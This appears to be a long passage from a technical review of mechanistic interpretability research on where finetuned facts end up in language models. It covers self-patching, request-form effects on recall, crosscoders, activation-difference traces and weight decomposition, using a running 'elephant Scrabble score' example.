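The last column of the table comes from self-patching, a form of activation patching in which both runs use the same model and the same question. The researchers save the vector at the first entity in the question, here "embryo", after a given layer. They then run the question again with this vector inserted after a different layer. If the answer changes from wrong to right, the saved vector contained information that the model could use at the new layer but hadn't used in the ordinary run.

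Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so there are 1,296 combinations of source and target layer. Dai and colleagues tried them all and counted a question as recovered if any combination gave the right answer. The 54% is therefore an upper bound on what moving this vector can achieve, and reaching it requires knowing the answer in advance to choose the right combination for each question.

Several controls suggest that the gains aren't only luck. Inserting the vector for an entity from an unrelated question raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 12% to 19%, while self-patching raised it to 50%. But this control had fewer chances to succeed, because it tried one patch per layer instead of one per pair of layers. Vectors from the original memorised question worked at much the same layer pairs as vectors from the two-hop question (a correlation of 0.80 in Qwen2.5-3B), which suggests that they carry the learned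 fact. In about 500 runs where the model had memorised its facts but failed to chain them, patching at the entity recovered 64% of the answers, compared with 14% at a random token.

Dai and colleagues concluded that finetuning first stores facts in early or late layers, where the model can recall them directly, but that the facts don't reach the middle layers, which combine facts. Once the model recalls the facts, the training loss is close to zero, so further training does little to move them into the middle layers. In the runs that eventually succeeded, at least one patch could often produce the answer well before the model could do so unaided. When LLaMA 3.1 8B had just memorised the facts, a patch fully restored the answer in 73% of these runs, while the model answered without a patch in only 12%.

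### A training method that aligns the layers

If the fact is in the wrong layer, training could try to put it in the right one. Dai and colleagues added a penalty for each memorised question,

|h_middle − h_late|² / |h_late|²,

where h_middle is the entity's vector halfway through the network and h_late is its vector three-quarters of the way through. Training treats the late vector as fixed, so the penalty pulls the middle vector towards it. The method uses no two-hop questions in training and no patching afterwards.

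| Model | Two-hop questions, ordinary finetuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

Recall of single facts stayed near 98%. Applying the penalty to the tokens just before the entity didn't help, so it matters where the penalty is applied. But the models still got more than four-fifths of the two-hop questions wrong, leaving their accuracy far below the upper bound that patching suggests. The researchers call the method a proof of concept.

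One of the pilot runs, on Qwen2.5-3B, also makes the interpretation less clear. Pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised the score to 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. The benefit may therefore come from making the layers more alike, regardless of which held the fact first.

### Is the fact really in the wrong place?

Self-patching moves a fact to a different layer and also changes how much computation it goes through. A vector taken from layer 27 and inserted at layer 18 passes through the layers in between a second time. A vector moved from an early layer to a middle one skips the layers in between, and if skipping them helps, they may have added something harmful.

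Balesni and colleagues tested more directly whether location matters. They trained only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on who was married to whom, then only the middle layers on where the spouses were born. The model should have been able to look up the facts in the right order, but it still answered two-hop questions at about chance level. The results of Feng and colleagues suggest that the right order may be necessary, but it isn't sufficient.

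Balesni and colleagues suggested that the problem is how the model represents the entity that links the two facts. "Hay" is an output when the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, but an input when it learns where Hay was born. Suppose the circuit for the first fact writes along the direction that makes the model say "Hay", and the circuit for the second reads along the direction that the word "Hay" produces in a prompt. If the cosine between these directions is 0.3, the second circuit receives an input of 0.3 instead of 1, and doesn't fire if its threshold is 0.5.

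An experiment by Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, fits this explanation. They built transformers that run the input through their layers twice and convert the linking entity back into an input vector before the second pass. When they trained these models to predict only the answer, two of the three versions answered almost all of the two-hop questions, while a standard transformer answered almost none. When they trained the new models to predict every token, as language models normally do, the models' accuracy on these questions rose and then fell, although they still recalled both facts.

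Alternatively, a model may learn to chain facts only for particular entities. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 100,000 invented people. Some of these people also appeared in two-hop statements, such as one giving the birthday of a person's friend. After finetuning on questions about part of this group, the best model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about the rest of the group. For people who had appeared only in separate biographies, accuracy was 1% to 2% in every version of the experiment, even when the model recalled 97% of the single facts.

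This could explain why Llama did better when the linking entity was a real programming language, which it had probably seen in many contexts. But Karmim and colleagues used small models and only two kinds of relationship. Feng and colleagues found that larger pretrained models could chain facts about invented people when the linking city was real, so the entities at both ends don't need to be familiar.

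Language models can struggle to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt, so finetuning does not explain all of the difficulty. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on two-hop questions about birth years stated in the prompt. Most did no better than guessing among three answers. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

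### The same fact behind a different request

A model can also fail to use a new fact when the task doesn't require combining it with anything else. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied models that can complete "The capital of X is" but not "- Capital of X:", which looks like an entry in a list. They wanted to know whether such a model has learned the fact only weakly or has never learned to retrieve it when the prompt looks like a list.

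Two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, were trained in two stages. In the first stage, one copy was trained on 1,000 invented capitals that appeared only in statements. The other was trained on the same capitals in five forms: a statement, a "Capital of A: B" entry, a question, a dialogue and an instruction. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all in statements. The table shows how often each copy then produced the right new capital.

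| Request | Earlier training on statements | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Only the first of these requests appeared in either stage, so the second copy could retrieve new facts in ways it had never practised with those facts. However, the list form differs from a practised form only by its opening hyphen. The last two requests in the table are less like the practised ones, and earlier training helped much less with them.

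The earlier facts helped even when they were false or weren't about capitals. Practising with wrong capitals raised accuracy on the list form from zero to 64%, and practising with currencies raised it to 90%. The model carried over a way of responding to the request.

### The state just before the answer

The end of the request affected accuracy most. Changing the list entry to "- Capital of X is" raised the first copy's accuracy from zero to 95%, while adding 30 tokens of unrelated text to the beginning made little difference. Jang and colleagues therefore examined the vector at the last token before the answer, which they call the context state.

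When the first copy ran on the list form, replacing its context state in an early layer with the one from "The capital of X is" raised accuracy from zero to 96.3%. The opposite replacement lowered accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect.

The replacement state didn't have to contain the answer. Accuracy was 95.1% with a state from a request about a different country's capital, 94.6% with one from a request about currencies, and 92.8% with one from a request about populations. Adding a single direction, computed from the difference between "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", gave 92.1%.

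Part of this effect comes from replacing the colon with "is", which is all that swapping the states does at the input to the first layer. In later layers, the context state also contains information from the rest of the prompt. At layer 4, a state from "The weather today is" still restored 73% of the answers. By layer 6, it restored only 2%, while a state from a request about another country restored 70%.

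A simple circuit could behave this way. Let x and i be perpendicular directions of length 1, where x represents country X and i represents "this request ends like a statement". If the model learned the capital from statements alone, the new circuit may take the dot product of the activation with x + i and fire when the result is above 1.5. The result is 2 for the statement, which contains both x and i, but only 1 for the list form, which lacks i, so the circuit fires only for the statement. Adding i to the list form's activation restores the answer, and the same i works for every country. This is the problem chanind described with "elephant plus grey", except that the extra feature describes the request instead of the animal.

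Earlier practice could help by making a colon produce i as well. The context states for the list form and the statement were much more similar in the copy trained on five forms, especially in later layers, which is consistent with this explanation.

Jang and colleagues also trained a model on the same statements about new capitals while shifting its context state towards the average state for another request form. They computed the shifts from other facts and tested the model without the shifts. The table shows accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they hadn't used to compute the shifts.

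| Model | No shift | Random shift | Shift towards other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |

In the simple circuit, the shift would remove some of i from the training examples, so the circuit would learn to rely more on x. Similarly, training on pink elephants would teach a circuit to rely less on grey. A random shift also helped in Qwen, which suggests that any kind of variation can help, though a relevant shift helped more.

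The problem may be smaller in models with broader training. Without earlier practice, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60% of the list requests, compared with 4% for the similarly sized Pythia-1.4B.

### Had the models learned the facts only weakly?

Weak learning can't easily explain the results of Jang and colleagues. After a statement, both copies of Pythia-410M gave the right answers similar probabilities and similar leads over the strongest wrong answer. The first copy's accuracy on the list form stayed at zero even with four times as much training on the new statements. A state from a request about another country could also restore the answer, although that state contained no information about the missing capital.

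Weak learning is harder to rule out for two-hop questions. Near-perfect recall shows only that the right answer ranks first when the model is given the trained question. The answer may lead by only a small margin, or its rank may depend on wording that the two-hop question lacks. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) compared activations on multi-hop questions with those on the separate questions, and concluded that models often fail to recall the relevant facts sufficiently within the longer question, even when they can answer each part alone. If so, self-patching may help by strengthening weak recall.

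Dai and colleagues found further evidence for this when they told Qwen2.5-7B to reason in two steps, and it answered only 39% of the two-hop questions correctly. A model that can reliably recall both facts should do much better, because writing down the first answer removes the need to combine them internally. The score was low partly because the scoring counted any response without the expected "Answer:" label as wrong. But the model may also have had trouble retrieving facts outside the question format it was trained on, the kind of failure Jang and colleagues found.

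The two failures are different. Self-patching works best at the subject of the question, where it changes which layer has information about the subject. Jang and colleagues could change only the state before the answer, without changing the subject's. In the terms of the grafting experiments, Dai and colleagues mainly studied what enrichment makes available, while Jang and colleagues studied what triggers recall at the last token. Unfamiliar wording can't explain all failures to chain facts, because Balesni and colleagues gave their models hundreds of solved two-hop questions with the same wording.

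### What this means for the elephant

Newgas was right that finetuning can leave old circuits without access to a new fact, but an old circuit doesn't have to change to use one. The circuit that links Tokyo to Japanese can use John Doe's new address because it already takes "Tokyo" as input. Circuits that compare numbers might likewise be able to use the elephant's score if finetuning represents it as the number 13. But if finetuning creates a new "high-scoring" direction, no old circuit has learned to read it, and the "dax" experiment suggests that the model would need further training on the consequences of such scores.

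Both problems in this section can occur even if the model has an elephant label. A circuit in the middle layers can't use a score that finetuning adds in a later layer, even if both layers represent "elephant" along the same direction. A circuit that has learned to respond to "elephant" only in statements may fail to respond to it in a list, whether it recognises the elephant by a label or by its attributes. Neither experiment tests whether the model uses a label or attributes, because self-patching moves the subject's whole vector and the context-state experiments leave it unchanged. So a model's failure to give the elephant's score in answer to a new kind of question is weak evidence that it has no concept of an elephant.

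*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) provides evidence about what new circuits read. The researchers finetuned models on invented facts that followed a hidden rule. In a fictional book, for example, every place in Europe might have a crab as its emblem, and every place in Asia a zebra. The training data included the emblems of some places but not the rule. The researchers then tested whether a model that had learned the emblem of Paris would also name a crab as Munich's emblem.

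They repeated this for 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before finetuning, they measured how accurately a linear readout could recover the original answer, such as the continent, from the subject's activation. Within each model, generalisation was better for relations with more accurate readouts (correlations of 0.87 to 0.92). The model's recall of the original answers was a weaker predictor (0.63 to 0.74). A model may thus be able to say that Munich is in Europe but fail to generalise from it.

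The errors also matched the readout more often than chance. For example, wrongly giving Munich the zebra corresponded to placing Munich in Asia. The readout's three most likely answers accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the subjects.

These results support Newgas's claim that new circuits read attributes the model already represents. They also suggest that a direction can matter for later learning even if it is only one of many possible readouts, as Bushnaq argued. But they don't show that the new circuits read only these attributes. A model could use a label for Paris to learn the emblem of Paris itself, and only its answer for Munich would have to depend on the shared attribute. Mehri and Schütze also excluded two relations about spelling, because a model can work out answers from a word's letters, so their results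 may not carry over to Scrabble scores.

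## Can interpretability tools recognise the same concept before and after finetuning?

Newgas expected interpretability tools to have trouble when old and new circuits read different versions of "elephant", while Bushnaq thought a good tool would show both. Several existing tools compare a model with its finetuned version, and most of them work on activations.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder, the tool Masip and colleagues used to follow features across tasks, learns a single dictionary for two models. Both models process the same text x, and the crosscoder takes in both activations from one layer. It calculates one strength fⱼ(x) for each entry j and uses it to rebuild both activations. Leaving out constant terms,

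activation before finetuning ≈ f₁(x) p₁ + f₂(x) p₂ + …

activation after finetuning ≈ f₁(x) q₁ + f₂(x) q₂ + …

Each entry therefore has a pair of directions, p for the base model and q for the finetuned one. If only the finetuned model uses an entry, training should shrink p to zero. Researchers sort the entries by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

D = ½ [1 + (|q| − |p|) / max(|q|, |p|)].

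*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies an entry as finetuned-only if D is above 0.9, base-only if below 0.1, and shared if between 0.4 and 0.6. D does not depend on the angle between an entry's directions in the two models, so these directions can be quite different even for a "shared" entry.

In the elephant example, the crosscoder could learn one entry with p = g + b + m and q = g + b + m + s. The lengths are 1.73 and 2, so D is 0.57 and the entry counts as shared. Comparing p and q would then show that they differ by s. This is close to what Bushnaq wanted from a good tool, but the crosscoder might not learn this entry.

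### How an old elephant can look new

The original crosscoders use an L1 penalty, which adds up f(x) × (|p| + |q|) over all entries. On a text about an elephant, at least three dictionaries rebuild both activations perfectly:

| Entries | Penalty | Active entries |
|---|---|---|
| One entry with p = g + b + m and q = g + b + m + s | 3.73 | 1 |
| A base-only entry for g + b + m and a finetuned-only entry for g + b + m + s | 3.73 | 2 |
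| A shared entry for g + b + m and a finetuned-only entry for s | 4.46 | 2 |

The first two dictionaries have the same penalty, so training doesn't favor the first. With the second, the model seems to have lost its old elephant concept and gained a new one, although only s is new. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. An entry is classed as finetuned-only even though the base model represents the same concept, because other entries reconstruct that concept in the base model. The third dictionary isolates the new feature but has the highest penalty. A similar penalty leads sparse autoencoders to learn "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle".

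Latent decoupling can occur even if the elephant direction doesn't change. Suppose both models use it for texts about wildlife, but only the base model uses it for circus posters and only the finetuned model uses it for Scrabble boards. A clear dictionary would have three entries, one for each case. But under the L1 penalty, two entries do equally well, one for all the base model's uses of the direction and one for all the finetuned model's uses.

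The penalty can also make a weak feature in the base model look absent. Suppose the loss is half the squared error plus 0.3 times the length of each direction. The best length for a direction is then 0.3 less than the true length, or zero if the true length is below 0.3. A feature with length 0.2 in the base model and 1 in the finetuned model gets lengths of 0 and 0.7, so it looks as if finetuning created it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

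### Testing whether an entry is new

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take an entry's finetuned direction q and find the multiple of it that best fits the activations a(x) of each model:

β = [average of f(x) (q · a(x))] / [|q|² × average of f(x)²].

They then divide the base model's β by the finetuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the entry is new, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it to the same degree. For the supposedly new elephant entry, q is g + b + m + s, and β is 3/4 in the base model and 1 in the finetuned one. The ratio is 0.75, a correct sign that most of the entry is old. For an entry that contains only s, the ratio is 0.

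The researchers separate the two causes by repeating the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and on the part it missed. A high ratio in the rebuilt part indicates decoupling, and a high ratio in the missing part indicates shrinkage.

They also tried a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest entries in each batch of texts instead of penalising length. One shared elephant entry uses less of this limit than two separate ones, so training now favours the shared one. The table shows how many entries each crosscoder classified as finetuned-only and how many of those were false (ratio above 0.6).

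| Finetuned model | L1, finetuned-only | L1, false | BatchTopK, finetuned-only | BatchTopK, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma's chat version, 109 finetuned-only entries had a base-only counterpart pointing in nearly the same direction (cosine above 0.9). Some pairs were often active on the same texts, as expected from decoupling. But about 60% of the pairs were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that finetuning can keep a concept's direction while changing when the model uses it.

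Minder and colleagues then tested whether the new entries affect behaviour. They added groups of entries to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For the first few tokens of an answer, adding the half of the BatchTopK entries with the highest D closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, D didn't identify which entries affected the predictions.

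Even the better crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that finetuning has made active in new situations. If the base model already had a direction for "valuable" and finetuning made it active for elephants with high scores, the crosscoder could produce a finetuned-only entry, just as it would for a new direction.

### Why narrow finetuning is harder to see

The BatchTopK crosscoders found no finetuned-only entries in the medical and reasoning models, possibly because their limit on active entries favours shared entries. An entry that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total by 1.2, so it is preferred to an entry that lowers the error by 1.0 in only one. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own limit, the crosscoder learned more finetuned-only entries, but decoupling increased and the number of truly new entries did not.

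Finetuning on a single fact makes this worse, because the new feature is small and rarely active. In the elephant example, the squared lengths of the two activations add up to 7. Leaving out s adds an error of only 1, or 14% of that total, and only on texts about elephants, even though s is the entire difference between the two activations.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore train the crosscoder on that difference as well. They reserve 80% of the entries for what finetuning changed and add a loss,

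|(activation after − activation before) − sum of fⱼ(x) (qⱼ − pⱼ)|²,

where the sum includes only the reserved entries. Shared entries can't help to explain the difference. To make the differences larger, the researchers also have the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the finetuned model another 100,000, then run both models on all the answers.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten narrowly finetuned models, including two trained on false facts. For each model, it looked for an entry that matched the finetuning and changed the model's behaviour when its direction was added or subtracted. Delta-Crosscoder found such an entry for all ten models. An earlier method that reserves some entries for shared features found one for six models, and BatchTopK crosscoders found one for four or five. When Delta-Crosscoder compared a model with an identical copy, the two directions of each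 reserved entry had almost equal lengths, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

One of the models had learned the false fact about baking cakes at 450°F. Adding the recovered direction to the base model made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before. The base model's existing circuits could therefore respond to the direction. But the question already contained the temperature, and the same direction made the finetuned model bring up baking when given unrelated prompts. The direction may represent the topic of the false documents, or a tendency to agree with them, more than the fact itself.

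### Traces in unrelated text

A much simpler comparison can reveal what a model was finetuned on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts the base model's activations from the finetuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, then averages the differences at each position. Changes that vary randomly between texts mostly cancel out. If the change specific to each text has length 1 and a random direction, the average of 10,000 such changes has length about 0.01, so a change of length 0.1 shared by all the texts stands out.

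The researchers interpreted the average difference in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model name the word a vector represents, and they added it to the finetuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. For a small Gemma model trained on the false baking facts, the first method gave "Culinary" as the most likely word. With the difference added, the same model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by starting to write about a method for baking cakes.

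The tests covered 33 finetuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20 of which had learned false facts. An AI agent that saw the results and could question the models was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the finetuning as an agent that could only question them. It was over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

The paper attributes the traces to overfitting on what all the training texts have in common. If every document is about baking, a constant shift towards baking lowers the loss on all of them, and nothing in the data penalises that shift on other topics. Removing the shift made the finetuned models worse on their finetuning data and better on unrelated text. Palit and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the top direction of the weight change. Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data removed most of the trace, but in some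 cases the models learned the intended behaviour less well.

These finetunes affected activations broadly, even though the models' responses to ordinary prompts often showed little sign of what they had learned. But the trace left in the activations need not be where a fact is stored. A shift that is the same for every text can't distinguish cakes from bread, so anything the model learned about cakes in particular also depends on circuits that respond to cakes. Training on a single Scrabble score among varied texts should leave a much weaker trace than training on thousands of documents about one topic.

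### Splitting the weights instead

All these methods compare activations, but in Newgas's problem two circuits read the same activation of the finetuned model in different ways. A crosscoder entry has only one direction for that model, so it can't show how the two circuits differ.

Bushnaq's alternative is to split up the weights and find out what each piece reads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts,

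W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + a small remainder,

where part i reads along vᵢ and writes along uᵢ. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method separate features in superposition.

Many sets of parts add up to the same matrix. To choose between them, the method trains a second network to estimate how important each part is for the model's output at each token. Training favours sets in which only a few parts are needed at each token. It also requires the output to stay the same when the unneeded parts are weakened or removed in any combination. There are too many combinations to check them all, so the researchers test random ones and use an adversarial search to look for the most damaging ones.

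A weight decomposition requires its parts to add up to the model's weights, without requiring the values they read from an activation to add up to that activation. This avoids the double counting that makes a dictionary with entries for both animals and attributes fail.

In the elephant example, suppose two neurons in the same layer use the old and new read directions, one for fears and one for Scrabble. The matrix that feeds them can be split in at least two ways:

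| Split | Parts | Needed for a text about fears | Needed for a text about Scrabble |
|---|---|---|---|
| By circuit | g + b + m → fears; g + b + m + s → Scrabble | 1 | 1 |
| By feature | g + b + m → fears and Scrabble; s → Scrabble | 1 | 2 |

With the second split, the Scrabble neuron gets 3 from the first part and 1 from the second. It fires only when its input is above 3, so it needs both. The first split needs fewer parts and shows exactly the two circuits Newgas described. But it needs fewer only if the training data contains texts where one neuron matters and the other doesn't. If both always mattered together, the two splits would need equally many parts.

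### How well the parts describe a real model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 parts at each token.

Two of the parts in one attention layer resemble the pair of elephant circuits. One responds to "it", and the other responds to words that often come before "is", such as "there" and "it". Both interact with a third part, which responds to forms of "to be". The first two have mostly overlapping roles, but the decomposition keeps them separate instead of merging them into one feature.

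The number of parts in use also stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the maximum allowed eightfold. Transcoders, which learn dictionaries of features for what a layer computes, used almost every entry added to the dictionary, often to split one feature into narrower ones. A concept such as "elephant" would be difficult to match between two models if it split into more entries whenever the dictionary grew.

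The description is still far from complete. The original model's loss was 2.71. Using only the parts that the method marked as important raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, about the same as the model's loss after 8% to 12% of its original training. Longer adversarial searches also found combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal made the output almost unrecognisable. The researchers argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to withstand every such attack, but it remains unclear how far to trust the list of important parts.

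### Removing German with one number

In June 2026, Bushnaq used the same decomposition to test whether the parts could make finetuning more precise. The goal was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving English. Instead of training new weights, Bushnaq trained only a multiplier for each selected part:

W = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The first attempt used 16 parts that seemed to be involved in German. It did better than a rank-1 LoRA when there was little German training data, but worse when there was more. It also often damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian, because most of the parts concerned foreign languages in general, according to their automatically generated descriptions. Only one description mentioned German alone.

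Bushnaq then trained the multiplier for that one part. Training on about four tokens of German text pushed German predictions to the level of random guessing and raised the loss on English by less than 0.1. LoRAs of rank 1 and rank 4 needed 32 tokens to do the same. The best solution made the multiplier negative, which reversed the part's effect.

French and Spanish were almost unaffected, although the training objective covered only English. Italian got worse, and the texts that activated the part suggested that the part wasn't purely German. A LoRA restricted to the same matrix still damaged all three languages, so the benefit came from choosing a particular part of the matrix, not just the right matrix.

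Bushnaq acknowledged that comparing four tokens with 32 makes the method look better than it is, because the decomposition had already used a lot of German text to find the part. Bushnaq also didn't compare the method with an edit based on a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder finds directions in activations, so there is no obvious way to turn one of its entries into a weight change with both a read and a write direction.

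### Could the same method add a fact?

Rescaling can strengthen, weaken or reverse what a part does, but the part still reads and writes along the same directions. If one part links elephants to a fear of mice and another links zebras to 16 points, rescaling them cannot produce a part that links elephants to 13 points. The German experiment therefore shows that changing a single part can remove an ability, but it gives little evidence about how a model accommodates a new one.

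Bushnaq suggested an extension that would allow some learning. Finetuning could change the selected parts, but only along read and write directions that other chosen parts already use. In the simplest case, the change to a matrix would be

ΔW = c u_score v_elephantᵀ,

where v_elephant is the read direction of an existing elephant part, u_score is the write direction of a part that produces scores, and training sets only the number c. The old and new circuits would then read exactly the same elephant direction, even in a model without labels, so Newgas's mismatch wouldn't arise. But the method could add only facts that combine features the model already has, and Bushnaq hasn't reported a test of it.

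Nobody appears to have tested the Scrabble case directly either. To do so, researchers would have to split a model's weights into parts before and after finetuning on animals' scores, find the parts used to recall old facts and the parts used to recall scores, and compare their read directions. They would need a control, because two decompositions of the same unchanged model may not give identical parts. Removing the attributes from both sets of directions would show whether anything specific to elephants remained. A 67-million-parameter model that has difficulty producing coherent English may not contain enough information about elephants, so the test probably has to wait until the method works on larger models.
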